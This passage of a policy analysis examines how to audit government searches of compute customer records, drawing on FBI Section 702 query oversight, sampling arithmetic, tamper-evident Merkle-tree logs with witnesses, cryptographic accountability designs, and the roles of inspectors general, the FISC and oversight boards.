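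Sampling is much better at catching repeated misuse than a single improper search. If an official runs ten improper searches and auditors read a random quarter of all queries, they have about a 94 percent chance of reading at least one. If the official runs only one, the chance is 25 percent. A single search of compute customer records can do serious damage, because an official needs to look up a company's training schedule only once to trade on it.

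The agency holding these records might run only 200 queries a year. Suppose two of them are abusive and an auditor reads 50 at random. The auditor would miss both with probability (150/200) × (149/199), or about 56 percent, which leaves a 44 percent chance of catching at least one. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the auditor would have to read 155 of the 200.

At that point it makes sense to read the other 45 as well. If each query takes 15 minutes, all 200 would take 50 hours a year. A small system should therefore audit every query. The agency would also not have to defend its choice of sample whenever someone found an abuse the auditors had missed.

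### Random, risk-based and full review

Full review became practical for the FBI only because its staff now run far fewer queries. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026), citing an FBI letter to Congress, reported that the bureau ran 7,413 U.S. person queries in the year to November 2025, up from 5,518 the year before. If each review took 15 minutes, one person could review all 7,413 in about a year. Reviewing the nearly 3 million queries from 2021 in the same time would have taken about 400 people.

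An agency with too many queries to read can start with the riskiest, which might include searches on politicians, searches outside working hours, repeated searches for the same person, or large downloads. If 10 queries in a log of 10,000 were abusive, a random sample of 500 would contain an average of 0.5 abusive queries. If the agency instead picked the 500 most suspicious queries, and these included 6 of the 10 abusive ones, the auditor could catch all 6 with the same amount of work.

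Risk-based review finds only the kinds of abuse that someone thought to look for. The other four abusive queries in this example look ordinary, so the auditor would never read them. The auditor also couldn't use the results to estimate a violation rate for the whole agency, having deliberately chosen unusual searches. Adding a few hundred random queries from the rest of the log would help with both problems. If the auditor kept finding abuses among the random queries, the agency would know that its warning signs were poor.

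NSD combines all three methods. It reads every U.S. person query, takes random samples of the others, and separately reviews all queries in certain risky categories each quarter, including batch queries. The FBI ran 3,486 queries in batches in the year to November 2025, about five times as many as the year before. It told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that it had not formally studied the increase, but thought staff had become more familiar with the rules and had more work that called for batches.

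Full review may now depend on the Justice Department's willingness to continue it. RISAA required it only until 20 April 2026 or until the Attorney General certified that the FBI had its own process for auditing these queries, whichever came first. The inspector general recommended that NSD keep reading every U.S. person query after the deadline, and the FBI answered that it would continue to work with NSD to do so. A law on compute customer records shouldn't let the audit requirement expire while officials can still search the records.

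### Automated monitoring

Software can check a search as soon as someone runs it, or beforehand. Comparing each search with its approval form could have caught about 106 of the 127 noncompliant U.S. person queries in the year after RISAA, including all the typing errors and missing approvals. The other 21 were searches without enough supporting facts or emergency searches with inadequate explanations, which are harder for a simple rule to detect.

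In RISAA, Congress required the Director of National Intelligence to study technology that would let the FBI monitor compliance in "near-real time" in any system holding Section 702 data. The director had to work with the National Security Agency, consult the FBI, and consider what each option would cost and whether the FBI could introduce it within a year. The study was complete by May 2025 and went to Congress in July. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, it concluded that the FBI lacked the resources to put such technology in place within a year.

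That finding reflects the FBI's budget and equipment more than whether monitoring works. The bureau plans to replace its aging main Section 702 system but had not set a date by October 2025. An agency building a new system for compute customer records could include automatic checks from the start, which would be much cheaper than adding them to an old system.

The FBI already has some of the tools for this. Soon after RISAA passed, the bureau's audit office introduced dashboards that show field office lawyers and senior managers their staff's recent queries in near-real time. Query Assistant, the office's tool for rating the risk of proposed searches, detects terms that probably belong to Americans, such as U.S. phone and passport numbers, and prompts the user to confirm the label. It can also compare a proposed search with past violations. Auditors could run similar software over the log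 to find likely undermarks among the queries that NSD doesn't read.

The government's booklet says the National Security Agency uses machine learning alongside human reviewers to audit its queries. It gives no results, so the claim is weak evidence that the method works. Such software might learn what an analyst's normal searches look like and flag unusual ones, or compare the written reason for a search with the case file.

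Software that looks for rare abuse will raise many false alarms. Suppose 7 of 7,413 queries are abusive, and the software catches 90 percent of the abusive queries but also flags 5 percent of the proper ones. It would produce about 376 alerts, about 6 of them correct. A person could read all the alerts in about three weeks, but might stop paying attention after the first hundred turned out to be harmless. Staff could also learn what sets off an alert and avoid it, as police officers did with Flock's filter for license plate searches. In a system with only a few hundred queries a year, software should help the auditor decide which queries to read first, but the auditor should still read them all.

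### Two auditors for the same queries

Since RISAA, the FBI's Office of Internal Auditing has also reviewed every U.S. person query. The FBI started this because, under the law, NSD's duty to review them could end once the bureau had its own audit process. Each week the auditors record in a shared worksheet whether each query met the standard, whether the right person approved it, and whether the search matched the approval. They also check internal FBI rules that NSD does not enforce, such as the deadline for uploading the approval form to the case file.

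Most of this repeats NSD's work, though NSD looks at the office's worksheet before contacting users, to avoid asking them the same question twice.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General proposed that NSD keep reading every U.S. person query and that the FBI's office stop duplicating that work. The FBI's office could instead examine matters NSD doesn't cover, or check only a sample of the U.S. person queries. NSD is independent of the FBI, has a long record of finding violations, and must report them to the court, so it says it cannot rely on another auditor's judgment. It also reviews all U.S. person queries at the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center, which lets it compare agencies.

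The FBI's office would struggle to take over the job. At the time of the review, its national security unit had three employees, three auditors on a contract due to end in 2026, and more than a dozen vacancies. It had no lawyers of its own, and NSD witnesses said it lacked the expertise to decide by itself which violations had to be reported to the court. The FBI had also begun moving the office into its Inspection Division, under a less senior leader.

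Some duplication can be useful, because a second reader may notice what the first one missed. If two auditors each caught 80 percent of violations and made their mistakes independently, together they would catch 96 percent. But NSD and the FBI's office share information as they work, and the inspector general found that it would often be hard to tell which of them had spotted a particular violation. That makes it hard to measure how much the second review adds.

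The Justice Department could estimate how many violations both auditors miss by having them review the same few hundred queries without seeing each other's notes. Suppose NSD found 20 violations, the FBI's office found 16, and 8 of these were the same. NSD would have caught half of the violations that the FBI's office found. If it also caught half of all violations, there would be about 40 in total. Together the auditors found 28, so they would have missed about 12. The number missed would probably be higher, since both auditors are likely to miss a well-disguised search.

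The inspector general's division of work makes sense if the FBI's office uses the time it saves to look for mislabeled queries in the larger pool that NSD only samples. The office had already started an audit of that pool covering April to October 2024. Its auditors work inside the FBI and can get data directly from the bureau's systems, so they are also better placed than NSD to check whether the logs are complete.

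## Making a log that cannot be altered unnoticed

The FBI produces the logs that NSD uses to audit it. If someone at the bureau deleted an embarrassing entry or rewrote the reason for a search before the weekly delivery, NSD would have little chance of noticing. Nobody has shown that this happened, but any agency that keeps the only full log of its own searches could do it, and so could a database administrator without the agency's leaders knowing. A tamper-evident log lets anyone who holds an earlier fingerprint of the log detect such changes, though it doesn't prevent them.

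### Hashes and hash chains

The fingerprint is a hash, a short, fixed-length string that software computes from data of any size. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32-byte hashes. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The latest hash therefore depends on every entry in the log. Suppose an auditor writes down the latest hash on Friday, and on Saturday an employee changes the reason for a search made in March. The March entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry. The employee can hide this by recomputing every later hash, which takes a moment, but the hash for Friday's last entry will then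 differ from the auditor's copy.

The protection comes from that outside copy, because an agency that keeps all its hashes to itself can rewrite the entire chain unnoticed. An agency that does share hashes can still change any entry made since it last sent one, so sending them weekly leaves up to a week of entries open to tampering. Sending one after every search would take almost no extra work.

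Hash chains are slow to check. To confirm that an entry belongs to the chain, an auditor has to work through every later entry, including some the auditor may have no right to read.

### A tree of four entries

A Merkle tree solves this problem by hashing each entry, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, called the root, is left.

Real hashes are too long to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy function that gives three-digit numbers. It combines two hashes by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results, and keeping the last three digits. The example has four log entries, with the hashes 214, 583, 907 and 362.

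- **First pair:** 3 × 214 + 7 × 583 = 4,723, which gives 723
- **Second pair:** 3 × 907 + 7 × 362 = 5,255, which gives 255
- **Root:** 3 × 723 + 7 × 255 = 3,954, which gives 954

If an employee rewrites the third entry and its hash becomes 118, the hash of the second pair becomes 888 and the root becomes 385. An auditor who wrote down the original root, 954, can tell that something in the log has changed.

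An inclusion proof is the list of hashes an auditor needs to confirm that one entry is in the tree. For the third entry, the agency supplies 362 and 723. The auditor hashes the entry to get 907, combines it with 362 to get 255, and combines 723 with 255 to get 954, which matches the root. The auditor has now checked the third entry without seeing the other three.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains an earlier one unchanged. Suppose the auditor recorded the root, 723, when the log had two entries. To show that the four-entry log extends it, the agency supplies 255, which the auditor combines with 723 to get 954 again. If the agency had changed either of the first two entries, the old root would no longer lead to the new one.

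Anyone could cheat with the toy function by working out which number would produce a chosen root, but there is no known practical way to do that with SHA-256.

### Large logs and signed tree heads

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, because 2<sup>20</sup> is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes. A log of one year of the FBI's U.S. person queries, about 7,400 entries, would need 13 hashes, or 416 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash than an inclusion proof, according to *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for logs of website certificates. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes such logs for the actions of AI agents, cites an earlier result in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

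The agency gives out each root in a signed tree head, which also contains the number of entries, the time and the agency's digital signature. The signature prevents the agency from later denying that it issued the root. Two signed heads that no consistency proof can connect give an auditor evidence that the agency changed its log.

A tree protects only the data that goes into its hashes. In August 2025 the internet company Cloudflare learned that one field in some of its certificate logs was incomplete. The tree did not cover that field, so Cloudflare could plan to rewrite it without breaking any proof (Valenta and Ayer, 2025, *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*). If an agency's query log hashed only the search term and date, the agency could rewrite the reason for a search in the same way.

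Certificate Transparency is the best-tested system of this kind. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm that a website is genuine, and the companies that issue certificates record them in public logs. Website owners can then check the logs for certificates they didn't request. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) reports that these logs revealed improper certificates issued by Symantec. The system works because website owners know which certificates are genuine. A cloud customer usually doesn't know that the government has queried its records, or whether the query was justified, so a query log still needs an auditor who can read the entries.

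### Showing different logs to different auditors

In a split-view attack, an agency would keep two versions of its log and show them to different auditors. In the four-entry example, it could show one auditor the log with root 954 and another the log with root 385. If the agency only appended entries to each version from then on, both auditors' consistency proofs would succeed. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator could do this, and that users therefore have to trust the operator unless some further check exists.

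Comparing tree heads exposes the attack, and an independent party called a witness can do this routinely. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a witness receives a tree head, checks that it is consistent with the last one it signed, and adds its signature. One honest witness is enough to show that its version of the log has only grown, but several are needed to show that everyone has the same version.

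If there are five witnesses and auditors accept only tree heads signed by four of them, two conflicting heads would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. An honest witness would refuse, because no consistency proof connects the two. If auditors accepted two signatures, the agency could show one version to two witnesses and the other version to two others, and all four could sign in good faith. Auditors should therefore require signatures from more than half of the witnesses. The more signatures they require, the more likely it is that a few broken computers will delay the log.

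Witnesses see only hashes, not the entries, so they don't need security clearances. A court, a congressional committee, a university and a cloud provider could witness an agency's query log without learning whom the agency searched for.

Public witness networks are still young. transparency.dev describes 15 purpose-built devices, kept by volunteers around the world but operated by a single team. A newer page on the same site lists staging witnesses run by a Google team that was still preparing its production service. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* also describes test and staging witnesses but gives no launch date for the production version. A government log would need only a handful of named witnesses, so it could be set up before these networks mature. Outside checking is already in use on a large scale. *Auditing Key Transparency*, by Galicer, Meunier and Lewi, describes how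 Cloudflare audits the log of encryption keys that WhatsApp keeps for its users.

Witnesses can't detect an entry that is missing from every version of the log. A dishonest log operator could accept an entry, issue a signed receipt for it and then leave it out of the tree. Treitz used automated proof software to study this problem in Certificate Transparency and found that the basic system depends on the log operator being honest, and that exchanging tree heads doesn't remove that dependence. Checking receipts against the log removes it. Google already does this check for a random selection of certificates seen by Chrome users who have opted in.

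An agency's search software could likewise put a signed receipt in the case file after every search. Auditors could later demand an inclusion proof for each receipt.

### Designs for secret searches

Some computer scientists have tried to let outsiders check whether secret searches followed the rules without seeing the searches. The most developed design, in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018), is for court orders that make technology companies hand over customer data. Judges, law enforcement agencies and companies all post to a public log that nobody can edit.

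Judges, agencies and companies can post commitments, which are strings that hide a document but prevent its author from swapping it for another one later. Suppose a judge approves a demand for one email account. The judge posts a commitment to the order, along with the date on which its secrecy ends. The agency posts a commitment to its demand and a zero-knowledge proof that the account in the demand is the one in the order. Such a proof convinces readers that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company then posts a commitment to the data it handed over and a proof that this data matches the order. The public can check both proofs without learning whose account it was.

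In 2016, authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. This system could stop that kind of abuse, because someone who forged an order could not produce a valid proof unless a judge had posted a matching one. If linking a demand to a particular order would reveal too much, the agency can instead prove that the demand matches one of, say, the last 1,000 orders.

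Zero-knowledge proofs suit exact rules. One could show that an FBI analyst searched for the same name an attorney had approved, but not that the search was "reasonably likely" to find foreign intelligence, which is a matter of judgment. An auditor who is allowed to read the log can compare the two names directly, so the proofs are most useful to people who can't see the entries, such as the public or a foreign government whose companies rent American servers.

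*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) addresses the harder case where the rules are secret too. Its design lets an agency prove that secret records obey a secret rule, and prevents the agency from backdating them. Section 702 is a similar case, since the FISC's March 2026 opinion on filters was still secret in late November. But such a proof would have been of little use during the FBI's dispute with NSD, even if someone could have expressed the query standard mathematically, because the FBI could have used its own lenient reading as the rule and its searches would have passed.

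Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data*, designed a system called VAMS for British police requests for phone records. The police put each request in a shared log, and the phone company answers only requests that appear there. Encryption hides each request's details from everyone except the auditor and the person the request concerns. British authorities were making about 750,000 such requests a year, or one every nine seconds in working hours, so either of the two prototypes could have handled them easily. For compute customer records, an agency would probably have to delay the customer's access to the log entry, since a hacker who saw the request would switch to another provider.

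The fourth design limits what investigators see. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) starts from an FBI search for bank robbers. The FBI collected records of about 150,000 phones that had been near at least one of three robberies and found one that had been at all the relevant places and times. It also received the numbers of nearly 150,000 innocent people. In the paper's protocol, the records stay encrypted under the keys of several agencies, which together find the overlap and decrypt only that. If the overlap is unexpectedly large, any one agency can stop the process by deleting its key. Investigators could use the same method to find a cloud customer connected with three separate hacking campaigns without opening other customers' files.

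| Design | Who takes part | Main assumptions | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankle and colleagues | Judges, agencies, companies, the public | Courts follow the procedure, and agencies and companies don't collude | Proofs of 287 bytes, which take from a few seconds to a couple of minutes to create and under a second to check |
| Goldwasser and Park | Government bodies with secret records and rules, the public | A mathematical test can express the rule | No working version, by Frankle and colleagues' account |
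| Hicks and colleagues | Agencies, companies, people in the records, auditors, log operators | Agencies and companies don't collude | Capacity of 40 or 102 requests a second, depending on the prototype |
| Segal and colleagues | Several agencies, phone companies | Everyone follows the procedure, at least one agency refuses to collude, and no phone company colludes | 10.5 minutes to compare 150,000 records, and 110 seconds to trace about 27,000 contacts of a suspect |

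The timings show that computing power is not the main obstacle. But no court or intelligence agency seems to have adopted any of the four designs, and no newer version for government searches seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Simpler tamper-evident logs are more widely used. Sigsum, an open-source logging project, suggests using them to record emergency access to systems and the commands administrators type directly, both common ways to bypass an ordinary query log.

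### Searches that never reach the log

These methods can prove that nobody changed an entry after it was logged, but not that every search was logged. If the FBI had kept its query log in a Merkle tree with a hundred witnesses, every proof would have succeeded even though the log contained nothing about the searches that staff ran with the filter tool. Searches would also be missing if administrators disabled logging or searched a copy of the data. Frankle and colleagues accept that technology alone can't guarantee that a log matches what happened.

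Entries can also go missing by accident. In April 2026 the certificate company Certainly tested how quickly it could issue certificates. Its logging software couldn't keep up with about 300 a second, and 5,868 certificates were missing some or all of their audit entries, according to djeffery in *Certainly*, an incident report filed with Mozilla. The company was able to find the gap during its annual audit because the certificates still existed, whereas an unlogged search may leave no trace.

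An agency can prevent accidents of this kind by having the database return nothing until the log has accepted the entry and issued a receipt. If logging breaks down, searching stops, which gives everyone a reason to repair the log quickly. The agency would need a backup log for emergencies.

A tamper-evident log also can't show that an analyst's reason for a query is true. But it does preserve the reason's original wording and time, so an analyst who invented a reason can't change it unnoticed once an auditor asks questions.

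Such a log therefore doesn't replace the auditor. *SoK* (Hicks, 2023), a survey of transparency logs, cites research on English local councils, which had to publish datasets after the government ended their formal audits. The change weakened accountability because the public lacked the time and context to use the data. An agency that published perfect tree heads but lost its auditors would probably be less accountable than the FBI is now.

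### Matching two logs

A second log kept by a different organization can reveal searches that are missing from the first. If a cloud provider holds the customer records, the agency can log each demand it sends, and the provider can log each file it releases. An auditor then matches the two. Here is an invented example:

| Demand | Agency's log | Provider's log | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
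| 1041 | Ownership file | Ownership file | The logs agree |
| 1042 | Ownership file | Ownership file, usage figures | The provider released too much, or the agency's entry left something out |
| 1043 | No entry | Payment history | The agency failed to log a demand |
| 1044 | Login addresses | No entry | The provider refused, hasn't answered yet, or failed to log a release |

The auditor would probably start with demand 1043, since an official may have obtained a customer's records secretly. The provider's copy of the demand should show who signed it. The provider's copy of demand 1042 would show whether the agency had asked for the usage figures.

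Both organizations should give the auditor their signed tree heads before either sees the other's log. The agency could still add an entry for demand 1043 afterward, but the entry would come after the signed tree head, so the auditor would know it was late.

The auditor can do most of the matching without learning which customers are involved. Each demand could contain a long random number known only to the agency and the provider. Both would hash that number together with the customer's name and the type of file, and send the auditor the results. The auditor would then need to open only the entries without a matching hash. The random number is necessary because so few companies rent very large amounts of computing power that someone could otherwise hash the name of every likely customer and look for matches.

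A provider's log can't cover searches of records the agency already has. For those searches, the second log could come from a gateway, a separate server that another organization runs between the agency's staff and the database. Only the gateway would have the database password. It would release a file only if the search had a receipt from the query log, much as VAMS requires of phone companies, and would keep its own log of what it released.

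A gateway's log, like one kept in the database, would record requests from a tool that keeps no log of its own, such as the FBI's filter. It would not record the use of a filter that only hid messages already on the analyst's screen, or searches of a downloaded copy of the data.

Matching fails if both sides leave out the same event. Frankle and colleagues argue that an agency and a company each have a reason to report the other's omissions, because silence would make them look complicit. If they collude anyway, the last safeguard is that a judge may ask for the log entries when prosecutors use the data at trial. This safeguard is weak for intelligence work, which rarely leads to a trial.

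Companies may also be reluctant to report an official's missing paperwork because they want to please the government, especially if cooperation could help them win an exemption, as under Commerce's 2024 proposal. A legal duty to send their logs to the auditor would remove the choice, as long as nondisclosure orders made an exception for the auditor.

### Keys, mistakes and secrecy

Tamper-evident logs depend on secret keys that must be protected. Anyone who steals the agency's signing key can sign false tree heads. Witnesses limit the damage by refusing to sign a head that conflicts with earlier ones. Hicks and colleagues point out that the theft of a signing key casts doubt on everything signed with it, including documents from before the theft. A log entry would still be credible if witnesses had signed the log containing it before the theft.

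Agencies also have to replace keys regularly. IPng Networks plans to change its witnesses' keys every year and offers signatures designed to resist quantum computers. Quantum resistance matters for a query log because an auditor may need to rely on its signatures many years later.

If the agency encrypts the entries so that only the auditor can read them, losing the auditor's key would make the log unreadable, and a thief who copied the key could read every search. Splitting the key among five officials, any three of whom could use it together, would reduce both risks but slow the audit.

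Mistakes are hard to remove from a log designed to keep every entry. In September 2025, a software bug put incorrect data into two of the more than 4.5 million entries in a certificate log, and the operator had to retire the whole log and start a replacement (van Pelt 2025, *Retire halloumi2026h2*). An agency could do the same, but it might also use a supposed bug as an excuse to start over with a clean log. Any replacement should therefore need the auditor's approval, and the auditor should keep a copy of the old log.

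The agency can correct most errors by adding a new entry, but that isn't enough when the original should never have been written, such as the Texas officer's note about a woman's abortion. If the agency keeps the text outside the tree and only its hash inside, it can later delete the text and leave the hash, and every proof will still work. An official could also delete text to destroy evidence, so each deletion should require the auditor's consent and be recorded in a new entry. The agency should include a random number in the text before hashing it, and delete the number along with the text. Otherwise, someone could check a guess about what the text said against the remaining hash.

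Even a tree head reveals how many entries the log has. If an agency normally runs four searches a week and its log grows by 30 entries on the day after a cyberattack, the attackers may conclude that investigators are searching cloud customer records. The agency could add dummy entries to hide the pattern, but the auditor would need to be able to recognize them. It could also send frequent tree heads to a few witnesses who agree to keep them confidential, and publish one only every few months.

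## Inspectors general, courts and oversight boards

NSD is independent of the FBI, but both are part of the Justice Department and answer to the attorney general. An attorney general who wanted fewer violations on record could tell NSD's lawyers to look less closely, and even a perfect query log would not prevent that. Bodies further from the agency can check the auditors' work as well as the searches.

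The main oversight bodies for Section 702 are the Justice Department's inspector general, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The table compares their powers with those of the United Kingdom's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees British surveillance.

| Body | Opens inquiries | Compels documents | Orders changes | Refuses approval | Publishes findings |
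|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department inspector general | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, after a secrecy review |
| FISC | No, it has no investigators | Yes, from the government | Yes | Yes | Yes, after a secrecy review |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Yes, if it has three members | Yes, from federal agencies | No | No | Yes, the unclassified parts |
| UK commissioner | Yes | Yes | In limited cases | Yes | Yes, through the prime minister |

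### What an inspector general can do

Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, an inspector general can see the agency's records, subpoena documents from outsiders, and report to both Congress and the agency head. The agency head usually can't stop an investigation. The attorney general can block one at the Justice Department to protect national security or an open case, but has to explain the decision to Congress.

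An inspector general can only recommend changes, and can't publish secret material until the agency clears it. In September 2021, the National Security Agency's inspector general found that the agency had still not finished a system to stop analysts from running unauthorized searches on Americans. The public learned of this only because the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that campaigns for changes to Section 702, sued for the inspector general's report. According to POGO's *Declassified Report Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules*, the inspector general studied searches from two months of 2019 and made 13 recommendations. The agency appears to have dealt with them, since the inspector general no longer lists them as open. The released version still hides how many searches broke the rules.

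### The 2025 review of FBI queries

The inspector general's October 2025 review of the FBI is the best example of what such an investigation can and can't establish. RISAA required it and gave the inspector general 545 days, until 17 October 2025, to report to the intelligence and judiciary committees of both houses. Congress asked for:

- an evaluation of how well FBI staff followed the query rules, especially for searches on Americans
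- an analysis of which reforms had improved compliance, and whether Congress, the FISC or the FBI itself had introduced them
- a check that the FBI had carried out the reforms in RISAA
- an evaluation of the FBI's own audit office
- recommendations

Because Congress set these questions in law, the FBI and the Justice Department could not narrow them. But the deadline limited the reviewers to studying the year from 20 April 2024 to 20 April 2025, which they said was too short to show whether the improvement would last. The FBI's record before 2024 supports that caution, because the court and NSD kept finding serious violations after the first reforms.

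The reviewers read internal FBI messages, approval forms, audit results and court filings, and watched demonstrations of the search systems. They also interviewed 26 people from the FBI and the Justice Department, including lawyers, auditors and managers as well as people who ran searches. Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI employees searched Section 702 data that year, so the interviews are too few to measure what FBI staff in general think or do, though they are enough to learn how the system works.

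The review's most important limit is that the DOJ Office of the Inspector General relied on NSD's decisions about which queries broke the rules and did not judge any itself. It did so because NSD's lawyers are the department's experts and had uncovered many of the earlier violations. That was reasonable given NSD's record, but it means the review can't independently confirm NSD's high compliance rates. If NSD had become too lenient, the inspector general's figures would be too favorable as well.

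The reviewers could have checked NSD's judgments by rereading 150 U.S. person queries picked at random from those NSD judged compliant. If they had agreed with NSD every time, they could have been about 95 percent confident that they would disagree with it on fewer than 2 percent of the rest. At 15 minutes a query, this would have taken one lawyer about a week.

The reviewers were also unable to interview Dan Bongino, who became the FBI's deputy director on 17 March 2025 and was then responsible for approving searches on politicians and journalists. He declined a voluntary interview, and the inspector general decided not to try to compel one, mainly because Bongino had held the job for only the last month of the period under review. One FBI witness said that Bongino's early approach resembled that of his predecessor, Paul Abbate, whom the reviewers had interviewed before he left the FBI.

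The decision made sense for a review of that one year, but it left no account from Bongino of how he decided these requests. Bongino has since left the FBI, and the Justice Department's inspector general generally can't force former employees to testify. An inspector general who expects to need a senior official's evidence should therefore get it while that person is still in the job.

### Four recommendations and one refusal

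The inspector general gave the FBI and the Justice Department a draft, so that they could correct factual errors and mark secret passages. The FBI replied on 29 September 2025. The review ended with four recommendations:

1. Before letting supervisors who are not attorneys approve searches on Americans, the FBI should assess the risks and consider a trial.
2. NSD should keep reviewing every U.S. person query, even after the legal duty expires in April 2026.
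3. The FBI's audit office should add to NSD's work instead of repeating it.
4. The FBI should record every request for the deputy director's approval of a sensitive search, including those that fail.

On the first, the FBI reported its decision to keep attorney approval only after reading the draft, which may have influenced the decision. On the second, the FBI promised to keep working with NSD. It seems not to have acted quickly on the third. According to the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, FBI auditors were still reviewing every U.S. person query each week in December 2025.

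The FBI rejected the fourth recommendation as a burden with no benefit to privacy, since only approved requests lead to searches. The inspector general answered that Congress had considered these searches sensitive enough to require the deputy director's personal approval. Witnesses had suggested there were few requests to record.

The number of sensitive searches has since grown, from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff. Some of these concerned religious groups and needed only an attorney's approval. The increase makes a record somewhat more work to keep, but also more useful. If the deputy director approved nearly every request, for example, Congress might want to know whether the approval step still served a purpose.

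The inspector general can repeat the recommendation in later reports but can't enforce it. Congress could, by writing the requirement into law.

### How the court uses its yearly approval

The FISC has leverage that an inspector general lacks, because Section 702 collection needs the court's approval every year. If the court finds a fault in the government's procedures, the government has 30 days to correct it or stop using the affected part, though it can usually keep using that part during an appeal.

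After the court ruled against the FBI's query procedures in October 2018, the government appealed and lost, and the court approved new procedures in September 2019. The FBI could keep searching in the meantime.

In later years the court approved the procedures but warned that it might refuse next time. These warnings led to changes the court had not directly ordered, such as the FBI's switch from a menu of reasons to free text. Other reforms came from the Justice Department's leaders, but the court's criticism probably influenced some of those too. Attorney General Merrick Garland cited the court's November 2020 opinion when he ordered the FBI to fix its errors.

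The court's threat to refuse approval is strong but hard to carry out. If a judge refused all approval because FBI staff had run improper searches on Americans, the government would lose intelligence on terrorists and foreign governments. A judge will hesitate to do that, and the FBI knows it. The court has more room to act when it can reject one practice and leave the rest in place. In October 2021, for example, the government proposed searching Section 702 data for foreigners who apply to travel to the United States. The court considered several privacy questions before approving the plan in April 2023.

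The court also depends on what the government tells it. Its rules require the government to report violations, but it has no staff to search for them. POGO recounts that in 2017 the court accused the National Security Agency of an institutional "lack of candor" for failing to disclose improper searches on Americans. The FBI used its unlogged filter tool from 2014, so the court renewed the program for about ten years without knowing about the tool.

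The process worked better once NSD had told the court about the filter. After switching the filter off, the FBI rebuilt it so that each use counts as a query, with the usual prompts and log entry. NSD accepted the new version, told the court, and let the FBI turn it back on later in 2025. The court objected to filters in March 2026, which suggests that some problems remained, but its opinion is still secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the objections concerned this tool.

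### Advisers who argue against the government

The government is normally the only party in the FISC, so the court appoints outside experts in law or technology, called amici curiae (friends of the court), who can challenge the government's arguments. They have security clearances. The outside lawyers who proposed in 2018 that the FBI write down its reasons for searches were amici.

Before RISAA, the court had to appoint amici only for new or significant legal questions, and it could decline to even then. It must now appoint at least one for every yearly review, unless it finds that this would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. It must also rule within 60 days, except in extraordinary circumstances. The court appointed amici for every Section 702 submission from RISAA's passage through the 2025 reviews.

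Amici still have some influence. In 2025 they warned that a new certification for collecting intelligence on drug trafficking would expose more information about Americans during the vetting of foreign travelers. The government responded by limiting when the National Security Agency could share such information. This is good evidence that amici can improve a rule before it takes effect. They are less useful for finding hidden violations, because they argue mostly from records the government supplies.

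RISAA also lets 12 members of Congress attend the court's hearings: the leaders of both parties in each house, and the senior members of the intelligence and judiciary committees. Each can send up to two staff members instead. The Justice Department's rules ban observers from taking notes, restrict what observers can tell colleagues, and exclude them from parts of hearings that involve protected information. Members don't have to accept these rules, but their staff do. In November 2025 the top Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee complained to the attorney general about the restrictions.

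Congress has leverage similar to the court's because it can let the whole law expire, as it did in June 2026. Opposition from both parties defeated a temporary extension, according to the Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). But the immediate dispute had little to do with how the FBI searched its data. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* reported that Democrats had opposed an extension since President Trump picked Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies. An expiry date forces Congress to consider the law, but doesn't ensure that it will focus on compliance.

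### Weakening the FBI's own auditors

In 2020, Attorney General William Barr specified that an assistant director, one of the FBI's most senior officials, should lead the new Office of Internal Auditing. The office was never fully staffed. It had found candidates for some vacancies and sent them for background checks, but a government-wide hiring freeze stopped the process in January 2025.

In March 2025 the FBI told the office's employees that their office would become part of the Inspection Division and lose its assistant director. The assistant director resigned in April, and an acting section chief who reports to the head of the Inspection Division took over. The Justice Department had not yet formally approved the move when the inspector general's review came out.

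The loss of rank matters because an assistant director can take a problem straight to the FBI's leaders, while a section chief must first persuade another manager, who may have different priorities. There is no evidence that anyone has blocked an audit this way. The office's staff told the inspector general that their mission had not changed, and the inspector general said it was too early to judge the effect.

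The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff reported in April 2026 that the office's work and its team of seven auditors had stayed the same after the move. That is only partly reassuring, because the inspector general had considered the office badly understaffed before then.

### The dismissal of inspectors general

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, which Trump had not done. Eight of those dismissed sued. In September 2025 a federal judge in Washington ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight, partly because the president could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

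The ruling suggests that the notice requirement can delay a dismissal and make it more embarrassing, but that it gives an inspector general little lasting protection. The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, was not among those dismissed, but he left for another post in June 2025. An acting inspector general was in charge when the FBI responded to the review.

Nothing in the review shows that the dismissals softened it. It records a disagreement with the FBI about logging refused requests and describes the audit office's staffing problems in detail. The greater risk is that an inspector general who can lose the job within weeks will be cautious in choices that outsiders never see, such as which investigations to open or how hard to press a senior official for an interview.

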